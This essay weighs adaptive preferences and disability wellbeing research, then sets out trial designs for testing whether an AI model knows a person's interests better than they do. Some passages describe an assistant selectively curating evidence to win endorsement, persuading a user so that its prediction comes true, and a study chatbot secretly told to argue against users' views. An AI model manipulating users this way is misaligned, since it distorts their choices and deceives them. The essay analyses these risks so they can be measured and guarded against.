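In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and says they are sour. The social theorist Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, used the story to argue against the view that we should simply satisfy people's desires. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him if he no longer wants them. And if people could adapt to anything, whatever anyone did would satisfy them.

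Elster defines adaptive preferences by how they form. In the fable of the sour grapes, a process the fox isn't aware of changes what he wants, which spares him the frustration of wanting what he can't get. Elster distinguishes this from character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want less. He also distinguishes it from learning. He suggests that a preference that adapted to a lost option should change back when the option returns, whereas someone who has learned something about the grapes will keep her new opinion.

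Ruth learned nothing new about the ward in those two days, so her change of mind looks adaptive. But she may still be right. The assistant thought the clinic would be better for her, and she now agrees, though for a bad reason. An adaptive preference is weak evidence of what is good for someone, but it isn't evidence that the opposite is good for them.

### One refusal, three tests

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object to adaptive preferences on other grounds, as Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. They judge how well someone's life is going by that person's capabilities, meaning what the person can actually do and be, such as whether they can read or move around safely. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, adaptive preferences are a common reason for rejecting the view that wellbeing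 is happiness.

One of Sen's examples is a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect very little, not because they were healthier.

Nussbaum lists central capabilities and holds that everyone should have at least a threshold level of each. On her view, a preference for a life below the threshold is suspect however it arose. Her view relies on a list of goods, as objective-list theories do.

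The philosopher Serene Khader's test also refers to what people need, but it gives the person more say. Khader is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in conditions that were bad for it, and would probably change if those conditions improved and the person had a chance to think it over. An outsider can suspect that someone has such a preference but then has to check with them.

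Amina is 35. Her parents sent her brothers to school but never offered to send her, and she says she doesn't want schooling. The three tests can give different results for her, depending on her history.

| Amina's history | Elster | Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|
| She longed to go at seven, gradually came to despise school without noticing the change, and can't read | Adaptive | Suspect | Suspect, so ask her |
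| She longed to go, deliberately taught herself to stop wanting it, and can't read | Not adaptive | Suspect | Suspect, so ask her |
| She came to despise school without noticing the change, but an aunt taught her to read and gave her a good basic education | Adaptive | Not suspect | Not suspect |

Asking Amina for her reasons could change an outsider's judgment of her preferences. Suppose she turns down a free evening class nearby. She may explain that it ends after dark, that she would lose two hours' pay, and that she is saving to send her daughter to school. In that case she values education highly and is rejecting only this class.

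### Making the best of it

The philosopher Harriet Baber thinks many supposed cases of adaptive preference are like this. People often choose the least bad option they have while still preferring better ones they lack. If Amina would go to a safe daytime class that paid for her lost wages, then her refusal never showed that she preferred to be illiterate, and an outsider who says her preferences are mistaken has misread them. A system that learns preferences from choices could easily make the same mistake, because its data would include only her response to the class she was offered.

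Baber's objection doesn't cover people who would turn down the better option, at least at first. But even they may not be making a mistake. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell which ones are by looking at how the person herself appraises them. A pianist who loses a finger and takes up composing may know exactly why her ambitions changed and be glad they did. This test works less well for Amina if her upbringing also shaped the standards she would use to appraise her preference.

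Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, has a different objection to dismissing people's preferences as adaptations. Suppose a woman who has been blind since birth says she is happy to be blind, and a sighted man replies that she has merely adapted. He could say the same of anyone content with their body, including himself, since he has only ever lived with sight. He applies the label only to her because he already assumes that blindness is bad, which is the point in dispute. Barnes notes that people could use similar reasoning to dismiss what other minorities say about their lives.

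This is a strong objection to using the label as evidence that a disability is bad for someone. A particular disability might still be bad for a particular person, but an outsider would need other evidence to say so.

The idea of adaptive preferences is useful for criticising injustice, but Rosa Terlazzo worries that applying it can be disrespectful. Telling Amina that her preference isn't really her own treats her as someone who can't run her life. Terlazzo suggests looking at the options a person had rather than the one she prefers. We can then say that Amina formed her preference without a decent chance of schooling, while accepting that another woman who had the chance might autonomously turn it down. That seems more respectful, and it is easier to verify. But we learn from it what was wrong with Amina's situation, not whether schooling would be good for her now.

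### The disability paradox

Disability is an unusually good test of outsiders' judgement, because researchers can compare what people expect a life to be like with what those living it report. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. The researchers concluded that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on good relationships with other people.

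The figure also means that almost half didn't report a good or excellent quality of life. It isn't obvious what people mean by their answers, either. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who have a feeding tube, argues that they answer by reporting the good things they still experience, rather than by weighing the good against the bad. If so, a high rating is evidence that someone's life contains a lot of good, but it may not be a judgement of their life as a whole.

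In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) asked people how they felt at random moments instead of asking for an overall verdict. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure, most of whom had their blood filtered by a machine for about three hours, three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a small computer that prompted them several times a day to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Participants also estimated their average mood in various circumstances.

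| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate of their mood in a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate of their mood if on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate of their mood if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy people thought dialysis would lower their mood by about 1.05 points, enough to make an average moment unpleasant. The recorded difference between the groups was only 0.13, which could be due to chance. The patients also overestimated the effect. They thought they would have been 0.55 points happier if they had never been ill, so they seem not to have realised how well they had adapted.

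An outsider who had the mood records would therefore have estimated the effect of dialysis better than either group did. But the study was small and could easily have missed a real difference smaller than about 0.2 points. The patients had been on dialysis for just over three years on average, so the study provides little evidence about mood in the first few weeks. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire. The researchers also acknowledge that people may dread illness because of what it would do to their achievements or identity, which a mood score doesn't measure.

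### How large is the gap?

Health economists often measure how bad a condition is with a time trade-off. If someone thinks eight years in perfect health would be as good as ten years with a condition, they give life with that condition a value of 0.8. In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) combined 30 studies that used this method or similar ones and found that patients gave higher values than other people. The average difference was 0.20 standard deviations, so if the answers followed bell curves, a random patient would give a higher value than a random non-patient about 56% of the time.

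The gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings was 0.67 standard deviations when patients valued their own health. In the three comparisons of this kind that used the time trade-off method, it was about 2.4 years out of ten. The gap almost disappeared when both groups valued a written description. So being ill doesn't seem to change people's opinions of illness in general very much, but patients rate their own lives more highly than outsiders would.

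Part of the reason may be that a description of a condition leaves out most of the life of someone who has it. Kahneman (2008), a psychologist who studied judgement, argued that when researchers ask sighted people to put a value on being blind, "we are measuring fear". Someone imagining blindness thinks about losing her sight, but a person who has been blind for ten years spends very little of an ordinary day dealing with that loss.

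The two groups may also be answering from different starting points. *It must be awful for them* suggests that the gap may reflect a difference in perspective more than a mistake by either side. An additional loss seems to matter less the further we already are from where we started. To someone who can run, having to walk with a stick is a serious loss. Someone who already uses a wheelchair may see little difference between running and walking with a stick, but care a great deal about whether she can get into bed by herself.

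### What doctors believe

*Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 US physicians, 82.4% of whom said that people with a significant disability have a little or a lot worse overall quality of life than people with none. They said this even though doctors see far more disabled people than most of us do, which might be expected to correct their views. Physicians who had a significant disability themselves, or a family member with one, were about as likely to give that answer (84.0%, compared with 81.7% of the rest).

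The 82.4% and 54.3% figures are compatible, so together they don't show that most doctors are wrong. More than half of disabled people could have a good quality of life even if their average were a little lower than everyone else's. The survey question was also about disability in general, so doctors may have answered it with very different conditions in mind, such as severe mental illness or deafness.

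The evidence of error is better for more specific beliefs. Iezzoni and colleagues describe doctors who wrongly believed that patients with spinal cord injuries can never feel pain below the injury, and so refused these patients pain relief for procedures there. Others didn't discuss contraception with disabled women because they assumed the women weren't sexually active. The Independent Living Institute lists a 1990 study in which patients in rehabilitation for spinal injuries rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, while hospital staff consistently thought they were more depressed.

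*Surrogate Wars*, a paper about disputes over end-of-life care, reports that 92% of people living with a severe spinal cord injury were glad to be alive, but that just 18% of physicians expected to feel the same way if they had one. The paper credits these figures to Iezzoni and colleagues, but their survey didn't ask that question. The figures appear to come from a 1994 survey of emergency care staff. Being glad to be alive is a low standard, but a doctor who expects a patient to wish he were dead, when nine in ten such patients don't, is badly wrong about something important.

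### When the people who have left disagree

Some evidence suggests that outsiders aren't always too gloomy about other people's conditions, so they can't correct their estimates just by raising them. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with pain rated it as worse than people without pain did. The researchers had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign and is easy for others to underestimate. People also don't adapt fully to every disability. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites earlier studies in which becoming disabled lowered people's wellbeing, in some cases for the long term.

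Evidence from people who have recovered is the hardest to interpret. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (*Misremembering colostomies?*, 2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Surgeons had later reversed the operation for 100 of them. These former patients would give up much more of their remaining lives to avoid a colostomy than current patients would. Their answers were close to those of 567 members of the public, most of whom presumably didn't know what living with a colostomy was like.

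Former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, which seems to make them ideal judges, but the researchers suspect that they misremember their experience and rely instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. People seem to value a colostomy less once they have an alternative, which by Elster's sign suggests that current patients' preferences are adaptive. But if the researchers are right, former patients' preferences changed back when the option returned even though they now know less about living with a colostomy than they did before.

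Another possibility is that the two groups had different experiences. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* notes that many patients come to see their condition more positively only after several years. Someone who knows that her colostomy is temporary has less reason to get used to it, and may have it reversed before she does. Her low rating and a current patient's high rating could both be accurate if she is remembering a few bad months and the current patient is describing her fifth year. An outsider would need to know which of these explanations was true before trusting one group over the other.

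### Telling adaptation from learning

A keen walker is paralysed in an accident. He rated his life at 8 out of 10 before the accident, 4 just afterwards and 7 three years later. *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), a post on the blog The Dish, quotes the disability researcher Tom Shakespeare on several possible explanations for such a recovery. The man may have found another way to get around, using a wheelchair where he used to walk. He may have lowered his expectations, so that half a mile now pleases him as much as ten miles once did. Or he may have come to care about other things, such as eating out with friends.

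The rating is 7 in each case. A hedonist would count all of these as genuine recoveries if the man really feels that much better. Nussbaum might say that only the wheeling restored a capability he had lost. An AI system with only his ratings couldn't tell which had happened, but one with his messages might, because he would probably write about new routes in one case and new restaurants in another.

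The timing of a change in preference would also help. Ruth probably learned something if she turned against the ward job after an afternoon with a demoralised team, but she probably adapted if she turned against it the day after the hospital withdrew the offer. To tell which happened, the assistant needs dated records of what she wanted, what she found out and which options she had. It is likely to have these for Ruth, but not for Amina, whose options closed when she was a small child. A lifelong preference with no visible turning point could come from early adaptation or simply from contentment.

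The assistant could also see what happens when an option reopens. If the hospital renewed its offer and Ruth's enthusiasm returned at once, her dismissal of the job was probably sour grapes. The assistant would learn less about Amina this way. After 28 years she may have built a life that schooling would disrupt, so she might refuse it even if her preference began as an adaptation. The colostomy study suggests that even a clear reversal can mislead.

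### Learning the majority's mistakes

Most of the people whose writing and ratings train language models have never been on dialysis. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people what their mood would be on dialysis, and 100 of them are patients. If they answer like the people in the study by Riis and colleagues, the average is:

0.9 × (−0.38) + 0.1 × 0.63 ≈ −0.28

The patients' recorded mood was 0.70. A model that learned the average answer would predict more bad moments than good ones for someone about to start dialysis. In this example, patients deliberately make up a tenth of the answers, far more than they would in a random sample.

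The study where GPT-5.4 chose between whole lives scored the model by its agreement with the majority, which wouldn't reveal a mistake that most people share. If most people overestimate how bad it is to live with some hardship, a model has to make the same mistake to get a perfect score.

Giving more weight to people with experience would correct the dialysis estimate. It would also raise estimates of how bad pain is, as it probably should. For a colostomy, though, current and former patients both have experience and disagree, so the developer would have to choose between them.

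Recording only what people prefer also leaves out why. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't fully capture human values, and that AI systems shouldn't treat them as the final standard. A dataset that records only that Amina ranked staying at home above going to class would look the same whether she despised learning, feared the walk home or was saving for her daughter's school fees. An adviser who knew the reason could tell whether to question her opinion of school or look for a daytime class.

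## What test would show that a model knows someone better than they know themselves?

A test can show that a model knows someone better than they know themselves only if the person can score worse than the model. Most studies of prediction rule this out because they score the model against the person's own answers or choices. A fairer test would score both against something neither knew at the time, such as how a decision turned out. Even then, the model could score higher for reasons that have little to do with knowing what is good for that person.

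### From weakest to strongest

The table ranks five tests by how much a win would prove about someone's interests.

| Test | What a win would prove | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Matching people's self-reports | The model can reproduce what they say about themselves | It gets credit for repeating their mistakes |
| Predicting their choices | It knows their habits | It gets credit for predicting bad choices |
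| Forecasting their later feelings better than they do | It knows something about their future that they don't | Researchers usually see only how the chosen option turned out, and feelings may not be all that matters |
| Picking options they later rate higher | It chooses better than they do, by their own later standard | The model, or the option itself, may have changed their standard |
| Picking options they endorse after full information | Its choice survives their own informed scrutiny | Whoever supplies the information can steer the verdict |

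A model can match someone's answers better than their own earlier answers do just by filtering out their slips, which doesn't show that it knows them better than they know themselves. Predicting life outcomes, as Youyou and colleagues did, is a better test because the person's view of themselves can turn out to be less accurate than the model's. But knowing that someone will drink heavily isn't the same as knowing what would be good for them.

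The order of the last two tests depends partly on what wellbeing is. A hedonist would trust good records of how Ruth felt over her considered verdict. Endorsement comes last here because, if Ruth knew how both options would turn out, she could weigh her feelings along with everything else she cares about. Someone who thinks certain things are good for people whatever their attitudes would say that she could still endorse the worse life. If her two options are on a par, there is no right answer to find.

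Endorsement is also the easiest test to rig. Suppose the assistant shows Ruth twenty miserable messages from the last time she led a team and none of the cheerful ones, and she then agrees that the clinic is better. She has endorsed its choice, but only after it selected her evidence. Someone with no stake in the answer should assemble the material and include the best case for both jobs. Even then, nobody can show her how the year would have gone in the job she didn't take.

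### People against recommenders

The joke experiment compared a recommender with people's friends and spouses, but not with the people themselves. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares a recommender's predictions with people's own predictions about films. It uses data from MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films based on its members' ratings. In 2023 and 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members ignored 98.8% of these prompts but still made 26,020 predictions. In 551 of those cases, they rated the film at least a day later.

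| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of one member's films put in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |
| Recommenders the researchers trained | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |

The members were clearly better than the machines at predicting how much they would like a film. Adding a member's prediction to all the information the machines used also reduced the average squared error by 26%, so members had information that the ratings data lacked. They might have seen the trailer, for example, or heard about the film from a friend.

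The last column matters more for choosing between options, and there the members' lead over the trained recommenders could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better.

People are probably unusually good at predicting how much they will like a film, because most adults have watched hundreds of them, while few have held more than a handful of jobs. The members' correlation of 0.69 is far above the average of 0.28 for people's forecasts of their feelings about other events, so an AI has more room to do better than people at predicting their feelings about those events.

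Like most forecasting tests, the comparison also misses mistakes that keep people from trying something. Only about 2% of the predictions led to a rating, because people mostly watch films they expect to like. If Ruth wrongly expects to hate a film, she won't watch it, and nobody will discover her mistake. The members kept their lead when the researchers reweighted the sample towards films with a realistic chance of getting a rating, but reweighting can't show what Ruth would have thought of a film she would never have watched.

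### Letting a coin settle the disagreements

To learn how the rejected option would have turned out, researchers have to get some people to take it. Suppose 100 nurses each make ten fairly small decisions, such as which training course to attend or which shift pattern to try for a month. For each decision, the nurse and a model each name an option without seeing the other's answer. They disagree on 200 of the 1,000 decisions, and a random draw assigns 100 of those to the nurse's option and 100 to the model's. A month later, an interviewer who doesn't know whose option was used asks the nurse to rate on a ten-point scale how it went.

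Only the cases where the model and the nurse disagree can show which of them chooses better. When they choose the same course, she attends it whichever choice she follows. The 800 agreements might still reveal mistakes they share.

Including the decisions on which the nurse and the model agree would also make a real difference harder to detect. Suppose the model's options are a full point better, on average, in the 200 decisions where the two disagree. If researchers randomly divided all 1,000 decisions between following the nurse and following the model, the average difference would be only 0.2 points, because both would choose the same option in the other 800. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the trial would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time.

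With the disagreements alone, the number of cases needed in each arm is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.5 / 1)² = 98

The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The 2.5 is the standard deviation, and the 1 is the difference in points. So 100 cases per arm are just enough to detect a one-point difference. Detecting a half-point difference would take four times as many cases, or 400 per arm. That would require about 4,000 decisions in all if the two sides still disagreed on a fifth of them.

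A one-point win would be impressive, but the model still wouldn't always be right. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen rating from the model's arm would beat one from the nurses' arm about 61% of the time. Ruth would have contributed only about two of the 200 disagreements, so the result would be about nurses in general. Testing the claim about her alone would take some 200 disagreements from her own life, which she could supply for films or meals but not for jobs.

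### Complications in the design

The draw is made separately for each decision, so the same nurse sometimes follows her own choice and sometimes follows the model's. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls such a design "interleaved". It prevents cheerful nurses from ending up mostly in one arm. However, nurses may change during the study. If the model's first three picks turn out well, a nurse may start trying to guess what it would choose, and her later answers will no longer be entirely her own. Researchers should therefore check whether the results differ between early and late decisions. Ratings from the same nurse also tend to be similar, and researchers have to adjust for that because the formula doesn't account for this.

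Hiding who chose the course is hard, because a nurse who asked for the wound-care course will notice that she is on the diabetes course, and this could affect her rating. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people rated support from an AI higher when they had chosen the AI than when they had wanted a different partner, although its replies were no more empathetic.

If nurses react like the people in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, they will give lower ratings to options they didn't pick, which will bias the trial in favour of their own choices. A win for the model would then be more convincing, but a loss would be hard to interpret. Researchers could reduce this problem by sometimes assigning an option that neither the nurse nor the model picked, so that a nurse who didn't get her own choice couldn't conclude that she had got the model's.

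Some nurses will also ignore the draw. Suppose 30 of the 100 assigned to the model's option go back to their own. Dropping them would bias the comparison, because they are probably the ones who disliked the model's option most. Researchers should count them in the group they were assigned to, but then a true difference of one point would be measured as about 0.7, and the trial's power would fall from 80% to about 50%.

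### When the stakes are high

Ruth wouldn't let a random draw choose between the ward and the clinic, and even if she agreed, an ethics committee would have good reason to stop her. The people most willing to accept such a draw are probably those who see little difference between their options, and for them the choice may not matter much. The trial would therefore miss people who are confident but mistaken, whom a better-informed adviser could help most.

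For serious decisions, researchers can give a random half of the participants the model's recommendation and let everyone choose for themselves. This makes the effect of the advice much harder to detect. If the advice changes one decision in five, and each change improves the outcome by one point, the average gain is 0.2 points, and detecting it takes about 2,450 people per group.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of roughly this kind with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it. About 60% of the control group said they had followed its advice on hobbies.

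The personal advice had no lasting effect on wellbeing compared with the chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the personal advice reported larger improvements than those who didn't, but so did people who followed tips about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely to take advice and to feel better.

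This result is discouraging for AI advice, but it is weak evidence about who knows best. Participants didn't name their own option first, so nobody can tell how often the advice differed from what they would have done without it. GPT-4o is far behind current models, and it had far less information than eight years of someone's messages. People reported following even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, but the researchers didn't vary the stakes experimentally, which they thought would be ethically very difficult.

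### Equal information and generic good advice

The model might beat Ruth only because it has better records. To rule that out, researchers should show Ruth the relevant messages before she names her option, and give the model her notes on anything it couldn't have read, such as her afternoon with the ward team. Comparing her choices with and without the messages would show how much of the model's advantage came from its records.

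Small differences in information can change the result. When Chen and colleagues used monthly snapshots of the film data, their trained recommenders lacked members' latest ratings, which exaggerated the members' lead in ranking films.

The model also has to beat generic good advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is hard. In the study, people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Without knowing who had written the replies, they ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most upvoted human ones, and the gap widened when they judged the likely long-term benefit. The models had no information about the person beyond one post. The study didn't measure what happened to anyone who took the advice, but it shows that a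 model can give advice that sounds good without knowing someone's life history.

The trial with nurses therefore needs a third arm, in which they follow the same model without its access to their personal records. Suppose the personal version beats the nurses by 1 point and the generic version beats them by 0.9. The model may then know a lot about nursing careers and very little about Ruth. It could still judge her interests better than she does, as a doctor can with a new patient, but it wouldn't know her better than she knows herself. Detecting that 0.1-point difference would take almost 10,000 cases per arm.

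Luettgau and colleagues compared personalised advice with unpersonalised advice. Participants whose chatbots had access to their demographic details and questionnaire answers followed the advice slightly more often (78%, compared with 74%) and reported slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up. Their wellbeing was still no higher than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

### A model that changes what it predicts

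Suppose the assistant predicts that Ruth will come to love the clinic, and then spends a month praising it to her. If she does, the prediction may have come true only because the assistant persuaded her.

An earlier experiment on MovieLens, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022), shows how to measure this kind of influence. For each member, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted the person would like most and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group, asked members about films in the second without recommending them, and did neither with the third. About 1,000 members took part over six months.

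Members watched about 1.2% of the films that the site neither asked them about nor recommended. Asking about a film raised this rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added about another 1.8 points. A recommender scored on how often people watch its picks could therefore improve its score just by displaying them.

Recommendations had less effect on what members expected to think of a film. On average, they didn't move expected ratings towards the site's prediction. They did when members were unsure, but only by about 0.05 stars even for the films members were least sure about. The true effect may have been larger, because members who found a recommendation persuasive enough to watch the film dropped out of this comparison. People also tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, so an assistant would often be advising them when it could influence them most.

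Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden influence over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, and everyone used a specially built chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

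On the nurses' ten-point scale, with its standard deviation of 2.5, shifts of that size would be about 0.09 points and 0.9 points. One frank conversation about the clinic could therefore produce nearly all of the one-point difference the trial is designed to detect. The comparison is rough, because the researchers measured political opinions immediately after the conversation, while the nurses would be rating a month of their own lives. Persuasion also fades, and in a side experiment about social media the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 within three weeks.

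The weak effect of the hidden persuasion is not very reassuring. Basic income seldom came up, so four in ten people in that group never encountered the argument. Ruth's assistant would have far more openings, since she asks it about work all the time. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but the difference was so small that a trial couldn't rely on participants to notice the persuasion.

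The model should submit its choices and forecasts to the researchers before the trial starts, and shouldn't discuss them with the nurses until someone else has collected all the ratings. To test an assistant that does talk to people, researchers can copy the MovieLens experiment by keeping the assistant silent on a random set of decisions, and ask nurses what they want before and after. If a nurse's preferences move towards the model's choices only on the subjects it discussed with her, it probably influenced them.

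### Feeling known

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, found that feeling understood by a personal assistant didn't come with better ratings of it. Users may take that feeling as proof that the assistant does understand them. In the trial, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days discussing relationships with a language model. One group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a control group's had neither.

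The two personalised groups felt more strongly than the control group that the model knew them and had tailored its replies to them, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. But they didn't find it more useful or competent, or feel closer to it. All three groups found it more useful as the days went by. The researchers didn't report whether the advice improved anyone's wellbeing.

People can feel known even when nobody has used any information about them. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later, without telling them, he gave every student the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book. The students rated how well it described them from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. The sketch described someone who is self-critical, has unused abilities and sometimes doubts their own decisions,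 which is true of almost everyone.

Psychologists now call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. If Ruth's assistant tells her that she wants recognition but also needs time to recover, she may be struck by how well it seems to understand her, but most nurses would probably react the same way.

Researchers can check for the effect by having the assistant write a profile of each nurse, secretly giving some nurses a colleague's profile, and asking everyone how well the description fits. If the swapped profiles score as highly as the real ones, the assistant's descriptions aren't specific to anyone. But even if nurses can pick out their own, a description that Ruth recognises at once is mostly one she could have given herself. The assistant would have a better claim to know more than she does if she rejected what it said about her and later events proved it right.
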